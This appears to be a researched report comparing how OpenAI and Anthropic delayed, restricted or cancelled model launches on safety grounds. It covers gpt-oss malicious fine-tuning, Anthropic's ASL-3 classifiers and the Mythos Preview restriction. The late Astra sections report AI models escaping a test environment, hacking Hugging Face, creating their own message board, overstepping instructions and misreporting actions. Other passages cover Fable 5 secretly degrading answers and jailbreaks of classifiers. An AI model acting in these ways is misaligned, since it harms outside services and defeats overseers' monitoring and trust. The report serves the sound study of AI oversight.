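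Kokotajlo's claim about what happened next is more revealing than the missed approval. A product team might skip a review by mistake, particularly if the rules were new, and Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" suggests that the arrangements were still changing in early 2023. But once the board knew about the test and the complaints, it could have asked Microsoft to hold back the wider launch. If Shaw is right that a joint body approved that launch, the reviewers were consulted in time and chose not to object. If Kokotajlo is right that they did nothing, they may have doubted that an objection would work. In either case, there is no evidence that joint review delayed Bing.

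Sharing the model also weakened OpenAI's own safety work. Its staff could spend until March testing GPT-4 and training it to refuse harmful requests, but that protected only people who used the version they were working on. The public could use GPT-4 as soon as either company was ready to let people try it, and Microsoft was ready first, offering it in India and then in the February preview.

OpenAI's directors might have been able to intervene, since they oversaw the company that supplied the model. But according to Toner, Altman told them that reviewers had approved two features when they had not, and he did not tell them about India.

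## Postponing a launch until tests or safeguards are ready: voice, open weights and adult content

Unlike GPT-4, four later OpenAI products had a known launch date or plan that the company changed, citing safety: a voice-cloning tool, GPT-4o's voice mode, an open-weight model, and erotic conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave other reasons for the changes in the cases of the voice mode and erotic conversations.

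### The voice-cloning tool

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. The model can closely imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording and read any text aloud in it. By late 2023 OpenAI was using it in ChatGPT and in a text-to-speech service for developers, but only with voices made from professional actors' recordings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). A product that let customers copy voices they chose themselves would be riskier.

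TechCrunch reported a year later that OpenAI had planned to launch that product on 7 March 2024 and had already set prices. In a press briefing that March, OpenAI said it would admit up to 100 developers through an application process. On 29 March it instead announced a preview limited to about ten developers. According to The Japan Times (2024), a spokesperson said the company had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

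OpenAI described its original plan to reporters before changing it, so the change is well documented. The case is weak evidence of a safety team's authority, because the people credited with the change were outsiders and no public account describes what OpenAI's own reviewers recommended.

OpenAI said that imitating voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice using AI. Startups already sold voice cloning (Fortune, 2024), so OpenAI could not keep the technology from people who wanted to misuse it. But it could make sure that its own products were not used for the next imitation of a president, which would have been a sensible aim for a company concerned only with its reputation.

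OpenAI widened access to the tool in December 2025 but still limited it to "eligible customers", according to *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). This suggests that the election was not its only worry. A guide for developers that OpenAI had online in October 2026 includes the same limit. Customers must also upload a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent, and the voice must match the sample they want to copy. OpenAI had said in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that any broad release should include a check of this kind. It had also wanted a "no-go" list to block imitations of prominent people, but the guide does not mention one.

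Any developer using OpenAI's API can create a voice from a written description, without a recording of a real person. The restrictions therefore apply where the risk of impersonation is highest, and they have lasted well beyond the election. OpenAI's concern was probably sincere, although worry about legal claims from people whose voices customers had copied would have led to much the same rules.

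### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and launched the model's text features immediately. Employees later told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the risk tests before that launch into a week. The voice mode was to follow for some paying users "in the coming weeks", according to a message in the ChatGPT app quoted in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (Willison, 2024).

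On 25 June, 9to5Google (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to release the voice feature to a small group in late June but needed another month. In a statement that VentureBeat also quoted, OpenAI listed three tasks, only the first of which was clearly about safety: improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improving the user experience, and preparing its computers to serve millions of people without slowing the conversation.

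GPT-4o generates speech directly, so it could in principle imitate anyone it heard. OpenAI's system card, published that August, reported that the model had on rare occasions switched to imitating the user's voice during testing. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices and added a second system that stops the conversation if the voice drifts from the chosen one. More than 100 outside testers also tried the model in 45 languages.

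Much of this work began before the postponement. OpenAI had written on 7 June that red-teaming was under way, that it was building new filters, and that it would restrict GPT-4o to preset voices. It had another reason to be careful with voices. In May it had withdrawn one called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her.

The first users got the new voice mode on 30 July, about a month late, and OpenAI extended it to all paying subscribers from late September. The cause of the delay is not entirely clear, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether its work on refusals or its computing capacity was ready last. If the computing capacity was ready last, the launch would have slipped by a month even without a safety concern.

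### Two postponements of the open-weight model

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2, in the coming months. He promised that OpenAI would assess the model under its Preparedness Framework and do extra work because people would modify it after release. OpenAI was aiming for early summer.

On 10 June, Altman told users to expect the model later in the summer, "but not june". He wrote that the research team had done something unexpected and impressive and that it needed more time, a reason unrelated to safety.

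Altman postponed the open-weight model again on the evening of 11 July, California time. OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and he did not know how long that would take. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, wrote that OpenAI wanted to be proud of it "along every axis", which suggests that safety may not have been the only thing left to improve.

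OpenAI released two versions, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. It had planned to release them in the week of 14 to 18 July, so the second postponement lasted 18 to 22 days. The launch was 36 days late counting from the end of June, and OpenAI attributed only the later half of that delay to safety.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst misuse

Testing an open-weight model as its developer built it can be misleading, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained the model themselves, as a capable attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called this method "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

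The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They used OpenAI's own training tools, which are better than those most attackers would have.

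The retrained model still performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its own service and had placed below the "High" capability threshold in both areas. In biology, High means roughly that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after the hostile training.

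The advisory group's conclusion probably mattered more for an open-weight model than it would have for a hosted one. On 17 July, during the delay, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology as a precaution and gave extra safeguards. Such safeguards would not have remained effective on open weights, so if the group had rated the open-weight model High, it would have had a strong case against any release.

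But the group cleared the model, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if it had objected. No one has reported that the group requested the July postponement either. Altman announced it, and he may have been following the group's advice, his researchers' advice or his own judgement.

The researchers also asked whether gpt-oss would be noticeably more dangerous than the most dangerous open-weight models already available. They found that it might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology, but an existing model already came close on most tests. This is a reasonable argument for one release, but it weakens each time developers reuse it. If every developer compares its model with the last one another developer released, small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

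Another weakness is that Wallace and colleagues measured only the worst misuse they could produce at the time. Attackers can keep trying for years, with methods that did not exist in 2025, and may produce something worse. OpenAI had outside reviewers, including METR, criticise the method before the release, and adopted some of their recommendations but not others.

### Did a Chinese rival cause the delay?

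Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K2 on 11 July, the same day, California time, that Altman postponed OpenAI's model. Some observers suspected that OpenAI had seen Kimi K2's results and wanted time to improve its own model.

The dates are consistent with Kimi K2 having prompted the delay, and OpenAI had a motive to avoid an embarrassing comparison. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. However, OpenAI could not have trained a much larger model in three weeks, and the one it released was not designed to match Kimi K2 in size; its main attraction was that it could run on a single high-end chip. OpenAI might have used the time to improve the model's post-training, but no witness or document suggests that it did so because of Kimi K2.

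There is better evidence that OpenAI used some of the delay for safety tests. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, including Kimi K2, which was released on 11 July, so they must have run at least that part of the study after that date. They may have run the rest earlier, since Altman had promised in March that there would be extra testing.

The safety explanation is therefore stronger, though the tests OpenAI ran in July may just have been overdue work. Marketing may also have influenced the exact release date, since OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later. Kimi K2 probably made the release slightly easier to justify, because people could already download it and it was more dangerous than earlier open models.

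### ChatGPT's adult mode

On 14 October 2025, Altman promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December, when OpenAI was due to expand its age checks, according to heise online's *Adult Mode*. Fortune (2025) reported that after critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films. Sexual content had attracted users to AI tools since 2022, but had also caused legal trouble for the companies that offered it.

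The launch then slipped three times:

| When OpenAI changed the plan | New launch date | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | It wanted to improve age prediction first |
| Early March 2026 | None | Other improvements mattered to more users |
| Late March 2026 | None, with the project on hold indefinitely | It wanted to wait for long-term research and focus on its core products |

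Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, set the first-quarter target, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*. In March a spokesperson told Axios that the company was working on intelligence, personality and personalisation instead, and that "getting the experience right will take more time", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The Financial Times first reported the indefinite hold on 26 March, and OpenAI confirmed it.

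### What the advisers and staff objected to

On the day of Altman's promise, OpenAI also announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. OpenAI chose the members, who included researchers on child development and on young people's use of social media. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it.

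They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, had also been one of the plan's most senior critics inside the company. OpenAI fired her in early January, while the plan was still moving ahead. It told her the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's summary of another Journal report. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections, TechRadar reported. The timing raises suspicion but does not prove that OpenAI retaliated.

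### Why estimating age was hard

Adult mode depended on keeping minors out. ChatGPT already applied extra safeguards to teenagers who gave their real age when they signed up. In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing a system that estimates whether other accounts belong to people under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can send a selfie to an identity-checking company to regain full access.

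At one point the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to the Journal. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have let through about 12 million of them. The true number would have been lower because some teenagers had given their real age, but it could still have been in the millions. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

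OpenAI could let through fewer minors by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but it would then have to ask more adults for proof of age. It had also planned to limit adult mode to text. That would have removed the risk of explicit deepfakes but not of emotional dependence, the council's other main concern.

### What stopped the launch

The council's vote did not by itself stop adult mode. OpenAI received the objections in January but still hoped in March to launch in about a month, according to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting. NDTV reports that the Journal attributed the delay until then to competing priorities, internal caution and technical problems. The advisers may well have contributed to that caution, but nobody has shown how much.

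The Financial Times reported that by late March, investors as well as employees had raised concerns about the effect of sexual AI content on society. OpenAI was also having trouble training models to produce erotic content after training them to avoid it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. That would have been a reason to wait even without any objections.

Legal pressure was growing too. Panzer (2026) noted in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that OpenAI had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm from ChatGPT in 2025. Launching erotica with a known 12% error rate would have given future plaintiffs powerful evidence, so the error rate was a legal problem as well as a safety finding.

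Commercial pressure best explains the timing. OpenAI put adult mode on hold in the same week that it shut down its video app Sora, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company was dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products. But that only partly explains why it dropped adult mode, which Altman had publicly promised and which had obvious commercial appeal. The unresolved safety problems made the feature expensive to finish and risky to sell. The objections most likely made it an easy choice once OpenAI had decided to cut some projects.

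The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research on the effects of sexual chats. OpenAI has not published what findings would allow the launch or what error rate it would accept for age prediction.

OpenAI has continued to tighten the rules for younger users. In August 2026 it began moving every user it detected as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date in September, but that OpenAI had not cancelled it. OpenAI had still not launched it by early December 2026, about a year after the date Altman first promised.

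## Launching with added safeguards or to selected users: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 to the public under stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy effectively required the protections for Opus 4, but Anthropic chose the much tighter restriction on Mythos, which the policy did not require.

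### How Anthropic tested Opus 4 for weapons risks

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every earlier model had launched under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

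According to Anthropic, the higher level applied if a model had reached this threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anyone who wanted to launch with the lighter protections therefore had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold that ASL-2 protections were enough. But it had improved at some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the work of making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to reach the threshold soon. After launching 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next frontier model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

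Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring viruses, used tools better, and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which launched on the same day, improved more modestly, so Anthropic kept it under ASL-2.

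Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it had not established this. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. It called the use of ASL-3 precautionary and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. "Precautionary" is slightly generous, because Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model it could not show was below the threshold. To launch Opus 4 with weaker safeguards, the company would have had to finish showing this, or change or break the policy.

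### What the ASL-3 protections consist of

Some of the protections make the model harder to misuse, and the rest make its weights harder to steal.

The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that could be legitimate but were relevant to weapons, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

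Anthropic designed the safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. Experts had told the company that building such a weapon takes many steps, any of which can fail, so an attacker would need help repeatedly, and a trick that worked only once would be much less useful. For the same reason, Anthropic did not try to block isolated facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

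Slower, more accurate systems check conversations afterwards for attacks that the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. Before the launch, it ran a version of this programme using the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it found fixes. Customers with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology can apply for an exemption from some of the blocking.

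More than 100 security controls protect the weights. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up a lot of space, a thief would have to copy them slowly or cause a noticeable surge in traffic.

These measures have costs. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and running them takes extra computing power, though Anthropic described the amount as moderate.

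### Did the launch date move?

No earlier launch date for Opus 4 is public, and Anthropic has not described a delay. Anthropic changed the terms of the launch, and had decided to do so before the model's final tests.

Anthropic's early start on the classifiers probably prevented a delay. If it had begun building them only after finding that it could not clear Opus 4, it might have had to hold the model back until they were ready. Karnofsky credited the written policy with getting the jailbreak defences built, but nobody has described safety staff using it to oppose managers who wanted to launch Opus 4 without those defences.

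### The change to the security rules eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of people that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", as well as insiders whom a state had compromised.

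Critics on online forums pointed out that a "sophisticated insider" could be any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and outsiders did not know how many employees had that access. The gap also mattered for outside attacks, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. The critics suspected that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and had lowered it just in time for the launch.

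Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. It argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the danger that had triggered ASL-3, which came from amateurs seeking weapons. The revised policy still required controls against basic theft by insiders.

Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable, since an amateur who cannot make a virus is unlikely to manage a sophisticated theft. But someone else might steal the weights for money and pass them on, and amateurs could then use the model without any classifiers. The timing also looks bad, because a company that comfortably met the old standard would have had little reason to change it the week before it first applied. Anthropic may have been meeting that standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, but no public audit has established whether it was. If the critics are right, the company responded to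 the Opus 4 findings by strengthening its defences against misuse and lowering its security standard.

Another complaint was about Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic replied that it had replaced this promise in its October 2024 revision and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic was right about the thresholds, but the policy did not include the detailed warning tests promised in 2023.

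### Why Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

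Testing then showed how good the model was at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Without human guidance, the model found nearly all of these flaws and worked out how to exploit many of them.

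Anthropic published the system card on 7 April. In it, the company attributed its decision against a general release "largely" to these abilities, which could help attackers as much as defenders. The Glasswing partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Their terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

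The finding came before the decision and is an unusually concrete reason for it. The original plan is less clear, because Anthropic has not said publicly that it had planned to sell Mythos Preview widely. The decision is therefore best compared with the company's usual practice. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale.

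### A decision that the policy did not require

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' wishes, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and it expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

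The ability that kept Mythos Preview off the market was therefore outside the formal test for catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's leaders could have sold the model to the public without breaking the policy. Their decision not to is good evidence of caution, but safety staff could not have used the policy to insist on it.

The system card says "we decided" to limit access to the model, but does not identify who made the decision. It gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the "ultimate determination" of how a new model affects the company's analysis of risk, which is a separate question from who may use the model. The card does not describe anyone at Anthropic who wanted a general release. The security researchers supplied the facts, but it is unknown whether they had to persuade anyone.

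Anthropic also acknowledged limits in its review. It had discovered oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and its judgements increasingly depended on staff opinion because many of the tests with clear scores had become too easy for the model.

### The safer version for the public

Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted all its customers to have models of this class. ITPro reported that the company planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, used Claude Opus 4.7 for this, and also experimented with reducing that model's hacking abilities. On 9 June, Anthropic launched one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. It repeated this arrangement in September.

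| Model | Launch | Who could use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 50 organisations at first | Terms allowing only cybersecurity work |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Everyone | Strict classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Glasswing partners | Cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Everyone | More precise classifiers; users may look for software flaws but not write exploits |
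| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Vetted US organisations | Looser safeguards for security or life-science work |

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a dangerous subject, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders seeking rewards spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

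Anthropic accepted many false alarms to launch sooner. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model because it could not yet reliably tell the harmless ones from the dangerous ones, so customers who wanted Fable 5 for medical research could not use much of the model's capability.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. This is some of the best evidence that safeguards really were holding back a general release, because a company using safety as an excuse would have had less reason to move people off other work to remove the obstacle.

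The timing is harder to explain. On 2 June, when it extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, it launched Fable 5 with safeguards that it described as robust enough and said testers had been attacking for weeks. Anthropic may have meant that it lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise, since Fable 5's were strong but imprecise. Even so, the 2 June statement gave readers a misleading idea of how close the launch was.

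One safeguard drew immediate protest. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed deep in a 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to people doing advanced AI development without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic soon changed this so that the model openly refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user. Critics outside the company prompted the change after Anthropic's own review had let the hidden limit through.

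### The suspension in June came from the US government

Three days after the launch, Anthropic cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US government order, not an internal review. The order, issued on the afternoon of 12 June, required Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

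The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

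Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department sent a letter on 26 June letting a small group of security and infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5 again, but the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

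Anthropic's reviewers had judged the safeguards good enough, and the company defended that judgement throughout. The suspension was therefore not a case of a safety team withdrawing a model, though it was the most drastic restriction either model faced.

### How the restriction became a standard product

By September, Anthropic normally released its most capable models by offering one model with two sets of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that future releases could follow the pattern of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 launch, which included new tools and changes that addressed customers' complaints.

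The public version became less restrictive. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic said that users of its programming tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the company now let people use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software. The latest biology safeguards interrupted harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than the originals. Requests involving life sciences research still went to an older model unless the user had access to Mythos 5.1.

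In October Anthropic opened an expanded programme that let security professionals apply for three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. An emergency restriction on one model had become a permanent system for deciding who may use which abilities. This system may give safety staff more influence than an occasional veto would, because the company has to keep deciding what to block and whom to trust. But Anthropic has not said publicly who settles disagreements about those choices.

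### Computing power, publicity and exclusive access

Anthropic may have had other reasons to keep Mythos Preview from the public, most plausibly a shortage of computing power. After their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Fable 5 cost less than half as much, and Anthropic still warned that it might not have enough capacity to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions, so serving Mythos Preview to everyone could have been very difficult.

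Limited capacity may have made the decision easier and the wait longer, but it does not explain why Anthropic barred its partners from using Mythos Preview for anything except cybersecurity. The company could have rationed the model by price or let subscribers in gradually, as it did with Fable 5. It also offered partners up to $100 million in credits, enough at list price for 4 trillion tokens of input.

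The announcement brought Anthropic publicity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had presented the model in April as too disruptive for any existing safeguards and was selling a public version less than three months later. Sceptics had suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity in much the same way with GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the cases differ because OpenAI had acted on a general worry, while Mythos Preview would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software.

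The evidence favours Mowshowitz. Software maintainers had already patched the flaws that Anthropic described in April. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders verify later that it had the details at the time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic gained from the attention, but the danger it described was real and much easier to check than OpenAI's fears in 2019.

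Restricting access also benefited Anthropic commercially. It gave the partners, including some of the world's largest technology companies, a reason to work closely with Anthropic, and it made it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos Preview's answers. Yet if Anthropic had mainly wanted to sell exclusivity, it would hardly have given away so much access, admitted another 150 organisations, and then sold a closely related model to everyone for less than half the price.

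The danger of cyberattacks is the explanation that best fits both the April restriction and the way Anthropic relaxed it. The commercial advantages made caution less expensive. Anthropic could hold back the public version while still pleasing important customers, so the episode tested its priorities less than refusing to release the model at all would have.

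## Delaying one model and cancelling the next: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered hacking abilities like those that kept Mythos Preview off the market, while Anthropic's policy set no limit on them. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work on a model called Astra because the model might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with new safeguards and limits on access. Later that month the company cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions.

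| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models escape a test environment and hack the AI company Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week halt in some training and a longer hold on its largest run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
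| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |

### The finding of 7 August

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below Critical.

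On the evening of 6 August, after several days of striking test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. The announcement is strong evidence because OpenAI published it so soon after the finding.

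OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Its framework requires development of a Critical model to stop until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In early August OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and it announced the new controls together with that finding, so it could follow the letter of the rule and still continue any work that met those controls.

Further tests supported the higher rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), security experts had Astra attack a web browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving hints. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

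Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges that are hardest to fake, which involve real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this as a reason to keep Astra at High, but it chose the stricter rating. That rating did little to delay the launch, because OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

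### The hack that OpenAI noticed a week late

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of challenges in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some of the models broke out of the test environment. They hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part in the hack, but Astra did not. Fortune reported on 1 September that OpenAI did not learn of the hack until a week after it happened. Researchers later discovered that the models had also set up their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

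OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the hack. The weakness was in its research systems, where OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test or training run in which a model could use tools.

The incident changed what Astra's reviewers had to consider. Release reviews usually cover what customers might do with a model, but the harm at Hugging Face involved no malicious customer and occurred before any release. OpenAI now had to show that it could control a model better at hacking than Sol while still training and testing it.

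### Which event stopped the training?

News reports gave different reasons for the training pause. Axios linked it mainly to Astra's hacking ability, while Fortune linked it to the hack. OpenAI's posts describe several pauses, which started for different reasons and affected different work.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

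OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A model that practises with real tools can do damage during training, so a halt lets engineers close gaps before training continues. On 1 September, OpenAI attributed the halt to the Hugging Face incident and wrote that the halt had covered some of Astra's training.

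The 7 August finding led to separate restrictions on work involving Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of tasks to more secure systems.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for more than two weeks and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Holding back the large run was a costly precaution, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so the delay can't have made the model that OpenAI launched six days later any safer.

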